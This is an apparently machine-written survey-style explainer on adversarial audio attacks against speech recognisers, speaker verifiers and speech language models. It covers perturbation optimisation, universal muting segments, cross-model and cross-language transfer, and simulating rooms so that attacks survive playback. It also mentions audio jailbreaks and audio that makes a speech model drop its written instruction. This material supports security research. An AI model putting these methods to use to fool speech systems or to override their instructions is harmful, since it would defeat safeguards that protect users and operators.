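# How well adversarial speech attacks carry over to other languages, acoustic conditions and times

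## Adversarial speech attacks and how a generalisation gap is measured

An adversarial speech attack is audio that someone has altered or composed so that a speech system produces an output the attacker wants. A person may notice only a faint hiss, or may take the recording for music, while the system transcribes a different sentence, accepts the wrong speaker or carries out an instruction it should have refused. Papers on such attacks usually report a success rate, such as 98 of 100 trials. That rate applies to the recordings, language, playback arrangement and system version the researchers used, and it may fall, hold or rise if any of these changes. The size of the change is found by subtracting one success rate from the other.

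### Targets and goals

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), describes how speech recognisers usually turn speech into text. Software filters the recording, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to the features that matter most to the human ear. A neural network then assigns probabilities to characters, and a decoder assembles the most likely words. Whisper, a family of open OpenAI models that many recent attack papers test, generates its transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using both the audio and the text produced so far.

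A speaker verifier checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It stores a numerical summary of the enrolled voice and computes the same kind of summary for each new recording. It accepts the speaker if the similarity score between the two summaries exceeds a threshold (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*).

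Speech language models join a speech encoder to a large language model, so a user can supply a recording with a written instruction to transcribe it, translate it or answer a question about it. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech.

The easiest goal for an attack on a speech recogniser is to make it output wrong text of any kind. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) saw little value in this, because making a system misspell one word hardly helps an attacker. That objection applies less to attacks that damage the whole transcript, and *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that left transcripts close to useless. Carlini and Wagner instead tried to make the recogniser output specific text. They took 100 recordings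 from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, picked ten wrong sentences at random for each, and made the open recogniser DeepSpeech output every sentence exactly.

They needed less distortion to make the recogniser write nothing than to make it write a chosen sentence. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) suggests that silencing a recogniser in this way could get hateful speech past automatic moderation or protect a private conversation from automatic transcription.

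An attacker typically wants a speaker verifier to mistake one speaker for another. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes the common case, in which the attacker cannot reach the enrolled sample and so alters the new recording. With a speech language model, the attacker may instead want an answer that the model should have refused to give. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) measures this as the increase in such answers when clean audio of a spoken request is altered. Ma and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous goal, using audio to make the model drop its written instruction and perform another task.

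### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Many of these attacks share one general form. Write the recording as x, a long list of numbers (16,000 per second of sound in Carlini and Wagner's experiments), and the system as f. The attacker looks for a second list δ, the perturbation, such that

f(x + δ) = the output the attacker wants, while size(δ) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit on loudness. A computer runs the altered recording through the system and scores how far the output lies from the wanted one. With white-box access the attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients, and the gradients give, for every number in δ, the direction in which a small change would improve the score. The computer takes that small step everywhere at once, trims whatever now exceeds the limit, and repeats. If any wrong text will do, the score is the distance from the correct transcript and the search tries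 to enlarge it. With black-box access the attacker sees only outputs, and has to find good directions by trial or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it carries over.

The loudness limit stands in for something harder to pin down. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, defines a successful perturbation as one that listeners cannot detect, and no formula quite settles that. Researchers mostly fall back on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the speech with the perturbation in decibels (dB):

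SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

The bars stand for overall magnitude, the square root of the summed squares. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The speech has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation at 20 dB and a hundred times at 40 dB. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat noise at 20 dB as low enough not to disturb comprehension and estimate that noise is imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate. Nafez and colleagues kept the SNR at 27 dB or higher. Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB does not translate directly into an SNR of 31 dB, because they compared the peaks of the two signals and not their overall magnitudes.

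These differences matter because a modest change in loudness can outweigh every other effect. One attack in Olivier and Raj's study gave a recogniser an error rate of 49% at 30 dB and 96% at 20 dB. A comparison between two languages or two rooms is therefore of little use if the perturbation was louder in one of them.

Carlini and Wagner computed a new perturbation for every recording, which took about an hour of computing time each. This kind of attack cannot be used on speech that has not been spoken yet. A universal attack instead uses a single signal, which the attacker optimises over many sample recordings and then applies to others. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found a signal that would most likely make DeepSpeech mistranscribe any speech it was added to. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations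 to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) extended the idea to signals that make the system transcribe any utterance as a fixed phrase, such as "thank you", and compared adding the signal to the speech with placing it before the speech.

Raina and colleagues placed their adversarial segment before the speech. It lasts 0.64 seconds and probably sounds like static to a human, and Whisper transcribed nothing after it. Because the segment never overlaps the speech, they limited its length and amplitude instead of an SNR. "Universal" here means only that the segment works on new recordings. They trained a separate segment for each Whisper model, using only English audiobooks.

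### Error rates and success rates

The standard measure of damage to a transcript is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator aligns the system's output with a reference text, counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N). *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives it as

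WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

WER has no upper limit because insertions add to the error count while N, the number of words in the reference, stays fixed. If the reference has four words and the system outputs ten wrong ones, the four substitutions and six insertions give a WER of 250%. A system that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion.

The meaning of a WER depends on its reference text. A high WER against the words the speaker said is a success for the attacker, as is a low WER against the sentence the attacker wanted. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) therefore treats a high WER against the attacker's sentence as a good result for the defender. The unit can also change with the language. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) counts wrong words for English and wrong characters for Chinese,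 so the two error rates are not directly comparable.

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. (Papers often shorten it to ASR, which in the same literature also stands for automatic speech recognition.) The rate depends heavily on how strict that goal is. Carlini and Wagner counted only an exact match with the chosen sentence. Raina and colleagues counted a recording as muted if the transcript contained no words, while Ma and colleagues also accepted outputs made up of blanks. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), which tests whether speech language models go along with a question about a sound that the recording does not contain, uses another language model as the judge. That judge agreed with people on 92.4% of 200 sampled answers. This overall agreement is respectable, but if a judge errs more often in one language than in another, part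 of any measured difference between the languages comes from the judge's errors.

WER and success rate can even move in opposite directions, so an attack that achieves its goal more often can look weaker by WER. Ma and colleagues lengthened their muting segment against Granite-Speech from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds. When the model used beam search, which weighs several candidate outputs at once, the share of muted recordings rose from 17.3% to 46.0%, but the WER fell from 69.4% to 58.4%.

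### From attacked error to generalisation gap

Call the condition in which researchers developed an attack the source condition, and the new one (another room, dataset or language, for instance) the target condition. Recognisers make mistakes without any attack, and they make more of them in some conditions than in others. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, one defence that processes the audio before recognition raised the error on clean speech from 6.29% to 27.67% on one of the two test sets. An attacked error rate therefore mixes the damage done by the attack with errors that would have occurred anyway. To separate them, subtract:

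effect = attacked error − clean error, both in the same condition

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark of speech recognisers under noise and attack, use this kind of subtraction under the name "WER degradation". The generalisation gap is then the difference between two effects:

gap = effect in the source condition − effect in the target condition

A positive gap means the attack is weaker in the new condition, and a negative gap means it is stronger. The numbers in this table are invented.

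| Invented example | Clean WER | Attacked WER | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source condition | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
| Target condition | 25% | 70% | 45 points |

The attack's effect fell from 60 points to 45 in the target condition, a gap of 15 points (assuming enough recordings for a difference of that size to be meaningful). The attacked WER still rose from 65% to 70%, because the recogniser already made more errors there without the attack. Someone who compared only the attacked WERs would wrongly conclude that the attack grew stronger.

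Subtraction also has a weakness, because it ignores how far the attack could have raised the WER. Suppose the invented attack works by muting. Complete silence gives a WER of 100%, so the attack could add at most 95 points in the source condition and 75 in the target. It added 63% of that maximum in the source condition and 60% in the target, so by this measure it hardly weakened. Neither measure is wrong, but readers can calculate both only if the paper reports the clean and attacked WERs as well as the gap.

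For a success rate, the clean figure is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs without the attack. In Raina and colleagues' main experiment it was zero, because Whisper never returned an empty transcript for unaltered speech. They also put a segment of random audio in front of the recordings and it muted none of them, so the muting was not something any short noise would cause. For false identities, the clean figure is seldom zero. Kamel and colleagues recount an experiment in which professional impersonators raised the false acceptance rate from 9.03% to 11.61%, so the attack added 2.58 percentage points and most of the final figure was present without it.

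### Reused and rebuilt attacks

Researchers can test an attack in a new condition in two ways. They can use the finished signal unchanged, which we call a reused attack, to see whether that signal still works. Or they can run the method again from the start with the new recordings or the new system, which we call a rebuilt attack, to see whether the same weakness exists there.

Raina and colleagues learned their segments on audiobooks, then added them unchanged to the start of TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. In each of these collections, the segments still muted more than 90% of the samples for every model. All the speech was English, so the result provides good evidence about new speakers and recording styles but none about new languages.

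*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) rebuilds its attack, computing the perturbation anew on recordings in seven languages to make Whisper misidentify the language being spoken. For the languages with the most training data, such as English and Italian, WER rose by 16 to 60 points. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, WER under attack exceeded 100%, but that figure includes the clean error, which must be subtracted before comparing it with the other results. The results show that the weakness is not confined to English, but the experiment does not test whether a perturbation made for an Italian sentence would affect an Armenian one.

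Results from either kind of test are easy to misread. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, but an attack designed for playback might still succeed where those finished files failed. An attack that works in ten languages when rebuilt for each one may need a separate computation and access to the system every time, which is much less convenient for an attacker than a single file that works in all ten.

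The type of attack limits which tests are possible. A universal signal can be reused unchanged in almost any new condition. A per-recording perturbation is computed for one recording, so a researcher can reuse it in another room or on another recogniser, but must run the method again for a new dataset or language. Shah and colleagues left adversarial recordings out of their public dataset because users must compute the attacks separately for each recogniser they test. Their adversarial scores therefore show how vulnerable each recogniser is, but not how well any one signal transfers.

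Transfer between models is a separate question. Abdullah and colleagues define an adversarial recording as transferring from model A to model B if it was made to fool A and also fools B. In their 2020 experiments, recordings from gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of one architecture trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Nafez and colleagues, however, found strong transfer between closely related models. They computed perturbations on public base models and applied them unchanged to versions with further training in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. This raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, an effect of 76.2 points.

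Kamel and colleagues list transfer across models, datasets and acoustic environments as distinct properties, but a single test can easily change more than one of them. Suppose that a team builds a universal attack on English speech with recogniser A, then tests it on Polish speech with recogniser B, where both recognisers handle both languages. The whole gap splits into two parts:

gap = [effect(A, English) − effect(A, Polish)] + [effect(A, Polish) − effect(B, Polish)]

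The left bracket isolates the effect of changing the language with the recogniser fixed, and the right bracket isolates the effect of changing the recogniser with the language fixed. Both require the effect on A with Polish speech, and without that measurement nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the language. A fourth measurement, on B with English speech, is also useful because changing the language may affect one recogniser more than the other.

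## Why most evaluations use one dataset and one acoustic setting

Researchers usually test an adversarial speech attack on one or two datasets, mostly in English, and send the altered audio to the system as a file. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues grouped 18 attacks on speech recognisers and speaker identification systems by how the audio reached the system. Nine sent it only as files, eight played it through the air to a microphone, and one sent it over the telephone network.

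Voice authentication shows a similar pattern. Kamel and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2010 and March 2026, kept 86, and concluded that most earlier work tests attacks only digitally, without fully modelling the distortion that microphones and rooms add. Many evaluations also rely on existing collections of recordings, which rarely capture interruptions, changes in speaking rate or shifts in mood. The survey gives no count to support "most", but its summary table makes the claim plausible. Of the 14 attacks on speaker recognition in that table, three have a success rate labelled over-the-air, and a fourth is physical because the attacker speaks through plastic tubes that reshape the voice. The survey excluded papers that deal only with speech recognisers, so its conclusion may not apply to them.

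### Five evaluation designs

Recent work on speech recognisers is often just as narrow. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacked speech while the speaker was still talking. Their system takes in a few seconds of speech, predicts the next words with a language model, and computes a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the upcoming speech. They tested it on two English datasets and left over-the-air tests to future work.

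The table compares their design with four others. The five papers date from 2018 to 2026 and were chosen because they describe their test speech clearly. They are only examples, so they cannot show what share of the field works this way.

| Evaluation | Language | Test speech | Route to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | English | 100 Common Voice recordings | File; the finished files failed when played aloud |
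| Olivier and Raj, 2022 | English | LibriSpeech clean test set; 100 recordings for the slowest attacks | File |
| Raina and colleagues, 2024 | English | Audiobooks, TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings | File |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, 2026 | English and Mandarin | 999 LibriSpeech recordings; the AISHELL-1 test set | File; also 100 English recordings played through a loudspeaker to smartphones in an indoor setting |
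| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | English | LibriSpeech and Common Voice | File |

All five papers test attacks on models that anyone can download. A downloaded copy doesn't change unless someone alters it, so the model's name and version identify the target, and the date of the test matters little. Some evaluations are broader. *There is more than one kind of robustness* covers seven languages, and Nafez and colleagues tested their perturbations on models given further training in three languages.

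### Clean speech and shared recordings

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of people reading English audiobooks. It is free, but so is Common Voice, so price alone does not explain why researchers prefer LibriSpeech. Recognisers also make few errors on it. The seven that Olivier and Raj tested had a clean WER between 2.9% and 6.3%. Many recognisers were also trained on it. Xie and colleagues attacked one whose training data included 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and its clean WER was about 2% on LibriSpeech but 26% on Common Voice. On LibriSpeech, therefore, almost every error in an attacked transcript comes from the attack.

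An attack can look weaker on such clean audio than it would elsewhere. The Kenansville attack removes the faintest frequency components of a recording, which people hardly miss but recognisers may rely on. Olivier and Raj found that it barely raised the WER on LibriSpeech unless the change was easy to hear. Its inventors had used a different dataset and released examples of lower quality. Olivier and Raj suspected that the attack works best on speech that recognisers already find difficult, but they could not compare the results directly because the original paper also measured distortion differently.

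Olivier and Raj had a similar problem with a black-box attack that generates many perturbations and repeatedly keeps and recombines the best ones. Its inventors had tested it on Speech Commands, a dataset with only ten possible labels, where the attacker could choose which wrong label the model gave. Full sentences were so much harder to attack that Olivier and Raj stopped trying to force a chosen output and accepted any error. Even then, the attack raised the WER by only 7 to 20 points at an SNR of 20 dB.

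A shared test set removes this source of confusion. Olivier and Raj ran several attack methods against seven recognisers, always on recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set. All seven had been trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings. Two used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes speech in order. Two used Transformers, which relate every part of a recording to every other part. The other three were versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, a Transformer model that first learns from speech without transcripts.

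Carlini and Wagner's method, which is meant to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, succeeded on all 100 recordings against both Transformer recognisers, with quiet perturbations (37 and 40 dB). Against the two LSTM recognisers, it succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings and needed much louder perturbations (14 and 23 dB). The Transformers were easier to attack with this method, but the LSTMs were easier to attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is meant only to cause errors.

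Olivier and Raj could not fully explain the reversal, but differences between datasets are an unlikely cause because the test recordings came from one collection and the recognisers had been trained on the same speech. Olivier and Raj concluded that researchers should test new attacks on several models and new models against several attacks.

A fair comparison requires more than shared recordings. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares attacks that change the sound in very different ways, so one loudness limit would not have treated them equally. The researchers instead tuned each attack on separate recordings and discarded any setting whose audio scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic measures of speech quality. From the remaining settings, they kept the one that caused the most errors on the model they used to build the attacks. Xie and colleagues wanted to include a universal attack,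 but the published ones targeted other systems, so they computed a new one against their own target.

In voice authentication, results are not comparable even though testing is narrow, because most papers still use their own protocol. Kamel and colleagues point to ASVspoof 5, a public benchmark, as a step towards a common protocol. It is the first in its series to include adversarial attacks. It also uses crowdsourced speech and scores the speaker verifier together with the detector that should catch fake audio.

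### Why researchers stay with digital files

A digital file is the easiest input to control. Abdullah and colleagues describe sending it directly to the recogniser as lossless, whereas air and telephone lines can destroy part of a perturbation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that a sound travelling to a recogniser weakens with distance, mixes with its reflections and background noise, and picks up more noise in the microphone's electronics. The same file can therefore reach the recogniser as a different recording each time it is played. If researchers send the file directly, they can repeat the test exactly and another laboratory can check it.

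The time needed to compute attacks has also kept tests small. Abdullah and colleagues give computing times for only five of their 18 attacks, ranging from seconds to 32 hours. Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's method for 5,000 steps on each recording, compared with 100 for PGD, and limited it to 100 recordings.

Some newer attacks are far quicker. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* takes about 10 seconds per recording on a single graphics processor, or 2.8 hours for 999 recordings. Carlini and Wagner's attack took an hour per recording, so the same job would take almost six weeks. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and the newer attack only has to cause errors, while Carlini and Wagner's had to produce an exact sentence.

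An attack still takes a lot of computing when it must work in many different rooms. Researchers usually simulate playback while computing the perturbation, using room impulse responses, which record how a room delays, reflects and weakens a short sound. Kamel and colleagues argue that a quiet perturbation may need thousands of these responses to become robust, and that this is too much computing to repeat for every target.

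Over-the-air tests take time that faster processors cannot reduce, because someone has to set up the equipment and a five-second recording takes five seconds to play. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used 999 English recordings in its digital tests but 100, from three speakers, in its over-the-air tests. The researchers pointed a phone's microphone at a loudspeaker and kept the volume fixed. They also played unaltered speech to separate errors caused by the attack from those caused by playback. They call the experiment an initial validation and leave other rooms, devices, distances, volumes and background noise to future work.

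Most proprietary systems charge for every query, as Abdullah and colleagues note, and a long series of queries may also alert the operator. Kamel and colleagues report that FakeBob, a black-box attack on speaker recognition, needs thousands of queries for each recording. They would like future attacks to need fewer than 1,000, but even at 1,000, an experiment with 100 recordings would take 100,000 queries. The operator can also replace the model behind the service, and repeating the experiment would then measure a different system.

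Adding a language can mean preparing a new model. For English, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* computed its attack on OpenAI's released version of Whisper-small. For Mandarin, it first trained Whisper-small further on one part of AISHELL-1, a collection of about 170 hours of Mandarin speech. It used a second part to train the defended models and a third to test the attacks. Many languages have no transcribed collection large enough to divide this way. Kamel and colleagues find that attacks outside English have received little systematic attention.

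The supply of ready-made models limits tests in English as well. Olivier and Raj left out transducers, a type of recogniser popular for live transcription, because their software toolkit offered no trained version and training one would have taken too much computing.

### The arithmetic of a wider test

Suppose a team wants to measure one attack in five languages and four rooms, with three loudspeakers, at five distances and on three dates. Testing every combination would require

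5 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 900 combinations

With 100 plays of five seconds in each, the playing time is

900 × 100 × 5 seconds = 450,000 seconds = 125 hours

Playing the adversarial recordings would take 125 hours, or nearly 16 eight-hour days of uninterrupted sound. To calculate the attack's effect, the team also needs the error on the unaltered recordings in each condition, and playing those doubles the time to 250 hours. The combinations of room, loudspeaker, distance and date require 180 physical arrangements, which would take another 45 hours to set up at 15 minutes each.

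Computing the attack may be a small part of the work, depending on the method. If the team uses the same 100 altered files per language in every room, it needs 500 files. At 10 seconds each, they take less than an hour and a half to compute. At an hour each, they take 500 hours, four times as long as playing them in all 900 combinations. Faster attack methods have therefore greatly reduced the time needed to test more recordings or languages, at least where suitable models exist, but they have hardly changed the time needed to test more rooms.

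Extra recognisers add little work by comparison, because the team can save the microphone recordings and run each recogniser on them later. It can also test only a subset of the 900 combinations.

### Conclusions that one setting can support

One setting is enough to prove that an attack exists, because failures in other languages or rooms would not change the fact that a recogniser transcribed a sentence nobody said. A digital test may also match how a real attack reaches the recogniser. Chen and colleagues point out that an online transcription service receives audio without using a loudspeaker or microphone of its own, so a person who uploads an altered file attacks it in much the same way as a researcher does.

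A fixed setting also helps researchers find out which part of a method matters. To test whether text, including the predicted upcoming words, made their attack stronger, Xie and colleagues trained the same system without any text. With one second of listening and no delay before the perturbation, the WER was 35.6% with text and 15.2% without. The recordings, recogniser and loudness limit were the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

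However, that result comes from one particular timing. When the researchers added a half-second delay, the version without text did better, with a WER of 19.6% against 16.3%. Their comparisons between listening times are harder to interpret, because a longer listening time requires longer recordings and so also changes the test set.

A failed attack in one setting is weaker evidence than a successful one. Abdullah and colleagues saw almost no transfer between recognisers, but Chen and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, reported recordings that transferred from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft recogniser. Chen and colleagues suggested that transfer often fails because the altered audio contains only weak traces of the target phrase, rather than because speech recognisers are inherently resistant. Abdullah and colleagues' result showed that transfer was difficult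 with the methods and models they tried, but not that it was impossible.

A single setting also cannot show how common a weakness is. A success rate on LibriSpeech applies to audiobook recordings, which nobody chose to represent the speech that recognisers receive in use. Olivier and Raj measured a 91% success rate on 100 recordings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95%. A larger sample from the same collection would narrow that interval, but it would still apply only to clean audiobook speech and not to phone calls or noisy kitchens.

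Real-world risk depends on an attack's success rate, but also on who can reach the system, how often they try, whether the attack still works after the audio travels to the system, and what a success allows them to do. Kamel and colleagues report that attacks computed from gradients often succeed more than 95% of the time in controlled digital tests, yet they rate such attacks low for practical feasibility and very low for robustness to playback. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they reflect obstacles that a digital success rate leaves out, such as the attacker's need for access to the model.

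Ranking languages by vulnerability requires particular caution. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the main attack on an undefended Whisper-small produced an error rate of 75.4% for English and 72.3% for Mandarin, which is 70.7 and 66.0 points above the error rates on clean speech. These results don't establish that English is more vulnerable, because the two tests used different speech datasets, built the attack with different versions of the model, and counted word errors in English but character errors in Mandarin. Any of these differences could account for the 4.7-point gap.

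## What loudspeakers, rooms and microphones do to an attack

Most of the results so far come from files fed directly into a recogniser. When an attacker plays the file aloud instead, the loudspeaker, room and microphone change the sound before it reaches the recogniser. Early attacks failed when played aloud. Some later ones worked because researchers simulated playback while computing the attack, or stopped relying on a faint added signal. It is hard to say how well they work, because the studies are small and count success in different ways.

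### The signal path

A loudspeaker and a microphone each pass some frequencies more strongly than others, and the room adds reflections and noise. For speech x and perturbation δ, the whole path is roughly

recording = h_mic ∗ h_room ∗ h_speaker ∗ (x + δ) + noise

Each h is an impulse response, which a device has as well as a room. The asterisk stands for convolution, which applies that response to every sample of the signal and adds up the results. For a single response h and a played signal s, the received sample r at time n is

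r(n) = h(0) × s(n) + h(1) × s(n − 1) + h(2) × s(n − 2) + …

where h(k) is the strength at which sound from k samples ago arrives now. Suppose one wall sends back a copy of the sound at half its amplitude, along a path 3.4 metres longer than the direct one. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the copy arrives 10 milliseconds late. At 16,000 samples per second that is 160 samples, and r(n) = s(n) + 0.5 × s(n − 160). A real room produces a great many such copies. Engineers summarise how slowly they die away by the reverberation time, which is the time the sound level takes to fall by 60 dB.

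The equation leaves out the distortion that a small loudspeaker produces at high volume, which no convolution describes, and the noise that playback equipment adds before the sound enters the room. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, acknowledged this noise but modelled only noise added afterwards, because that made the computation easier and seemed to work well enough.

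### Why the perturbation suffers more than the speech

Convolution treats the two parts of the signal alike:

h ∗ (x + δ) = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ

At any one frequency, the room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by the same factor, but the speech can tolerate much more distortion than the perturbation can.

Room noise can be louder than an adversarial perturbation and still be quiet enough for a listener to follow the speech without trouble. For example, if the perturbation is 30 dB quieter than the speech and the noise is 20 dB quieter than the speech, the noise is 10 dB louder than the perturbation, or about three times its amplitude.

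Reflections harm an attack in a different way. In the example with one wall, the late copy raises some frequencies to 1.5 times their strength and cuts others to half, with a peak and a dip only 50 Hz apart. Speech stays recognisable because each sound in a word spreads over many frequencies and lasts for many milliseconds, and because recognisers are trained on many different voices and recordings. A perturbation is more fragile because the search adjusted thousands of numbers together until they changed the output for one exact waveform. Reflections change those numbers relative to one another and mix each moment of sound into the next.

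Equipment can also remove the parts of a perturbation that lie outside the range of human hearing. Yakura and Sakuma note that ordinary loudspeakers are not made to play such sounds and that microphones often filter them out. Timing is another problem for attacks on recognisers that cut audio into short windows. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, points out that the windows are not guaranteed to fall in the same places during playback as they did when the perturbation was computed.

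*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects of simulated rooms on ordinary speech and on adversarial perturbations. The target was Lingvo, a Google recogniser. Its word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.47% for files fed in directly to 15.42% in the simulated rooms, so it still worked fairly well. The success rate of attacks computed without regard to rooms, including those made with Carlini and Wagner's method, fell from 100% to zero.

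### Computing an attack for many rooms at once

An attacker rarely knows the impulse response of the room in advance. The usual answer is to make the perturbation work on average over many rooms:

choose δ to maximise the average, over rooms h, of P(target text | h ∗ (x + δ))

where P is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the attacker's text. Researchers borrowed the idea from work on images, where it had produced a plastic turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. A change to δ that helps in one room only, because it exploits that room's particular echoes, does little for the average. A change that helps in most rooms adds up. The search therefore drifts towards features that survive reverberation in general. Those features usually have to be louder, because the search can no longer depend on fine detail.

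Yakura and Sakuma tested how much this averaging contributes by trying to produce one short phrase with different combinations of three measures, which were the averaging, keeping the perturbation within a middle band of frequencies, and adding random noise during the computation. No single measure gave a file that worked when played. The frequency limit and the noise worked together without simulated reverberation, but only with a perturbation louder than the music that carried it (an SNR of about −4 dB for both pieces of music). With all three measures, the SNR was 9.3 dB for one piece and 11.8 dB for the other. Averaging over rooms thus let them cut the amplitude of the perturbation to between a fifth and a sixth, but the attack could work without it, at least for this phrase in their room.

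Qin and colleagues applied the method to whole sentences. They computed attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. The attacks succeeded 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly louder perturbation. They could reshape 81% of these recordings so that more of the perturbation lay below the threshold of hearing, and the reshaped versions still succeeded about half the time. Listeners who were asked whether a recording contained noise said yes for 6% of clean recordings, all of the robust attacks and 83% of the reshaped ones.

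The 100 test rooms came from the same random generator as the 1,000 used to compute the attack, so the test shows that the attack carried over to new rooms of the same kind. It is weak evidence for real rooms, which have furniture, background noise and loudspeakers. Qin and colleagues report that their recordings did not work fully when played through the air.

### From simulated rooms to real ones

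Yakura and Sakuma had already used real playback, with easier targets. They attacked DeepSpeech, the same recogniser as Carlini and Wagner, and hid each of three phrases, two or three words long, in each of two four-second clips of music. For the averaging, they used 615 impulse responses from existing databases. They tested in a meeting room, with the loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. For each of the six combinations, they found a file that DeepSpeech transcribed as the exact phrase in all ten plays.

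These perturbations were loud, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is nearly as strong as the music. None of the 25 people who listened to each file heard the hidden phrase unprompted, but between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal.

The way they chose the files also makes the result look better than it is. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version with a perfect score. A file that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so some of the chosen files may owe their perfect scores partly to luck. They also chose the files in the same room where they measured success. Playing the chosen files again in a second room would have been a better test of how well they carry over.

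Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Imperio*, used several rooms. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely word sequence. While computing the attacks, they simulated random box-shaped rooms. They made 20 attack recordings for each experiment, left out any that were too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each. The table gives their results for a version computed without knowledge of the real rooms, with WER measured against the attacker's sentence.

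| Room | WER, clear path | Exact sentence | WER, path blocked | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

The speech recogniser transcribed many of the attacker's words in every room, but rarely the exact sentence. It produced the full sentence in 4 of 60 cases with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, and in 1 of 60 with furniture or a wall in the way, when the loudspeaker stood outside the office with the door open. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that a single version of an attack is enough for a wide range of rooms. That is fair for the attacker they assume, who can prepare many recordings and needs only one to work, but the success rate for a typical recording is low.

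Their laboratory had adjustable acoustics, so they could also change the reverberation without changing rooms. When the reverberation time rose from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, the WER rose from 42.2% to 91.6% and the number of exact sentences fell from five to none. That attack had allowed for only a short echo. A version that allowed for echoes sixteen times as long was less affected. Its WER rose from 33.3% to 68.7%, and it produced two exact sentences at both reverberation times. Its perturbation was also about 4 dB louder on average, so the longer simulated echo may not explain all of the improvement.

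Schönherr and colleagues were surprised to find that attacks computed for rooms in general had a lower WER than attacks tailored to the laboratory, by 22.8 points when the carrier was speech, 12.8 points for birdsong and 2.1 points for music. They concluded that knowing the room does not help an attacker. However, both versions produced 6 exact sentences out of 60. The general version produced five with speech, one with music and none with birdsong, while the tailored version produced two with each. The experiment gives no sign that tailoring helps, but it does not show that a general attack succeeds more often.

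Six years later, real playback was still difficult for this kind of attack. Protopopov computed an attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 using more than 700 simulated rooms, with every room included at each step. The search made the task harder only after the file had produced the target text in every simulated room, so a finished file had worked in all of them. He then played one file ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The best version produced the exact text in four plays out of ten.

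The success rate was about 60 percentage points lower in the real room than in the simulated ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Four successes in ten plays are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%, and all ten plays used one file in one arrangement. The failures were often near misses, as the best version's average WER against the target text was only 9%.

Protopopov also left out parts of the simulation one at a time. The success rate was 40% with the full simulation, 20% without the simulated loudspeaker and microphone, and 10% without random timing shifts. Without the simulated rooms, no play succeeded and the WER was 87%. The gaps between 10%, 20% and 40% are only one or two plays, but the WER showed the same trend.

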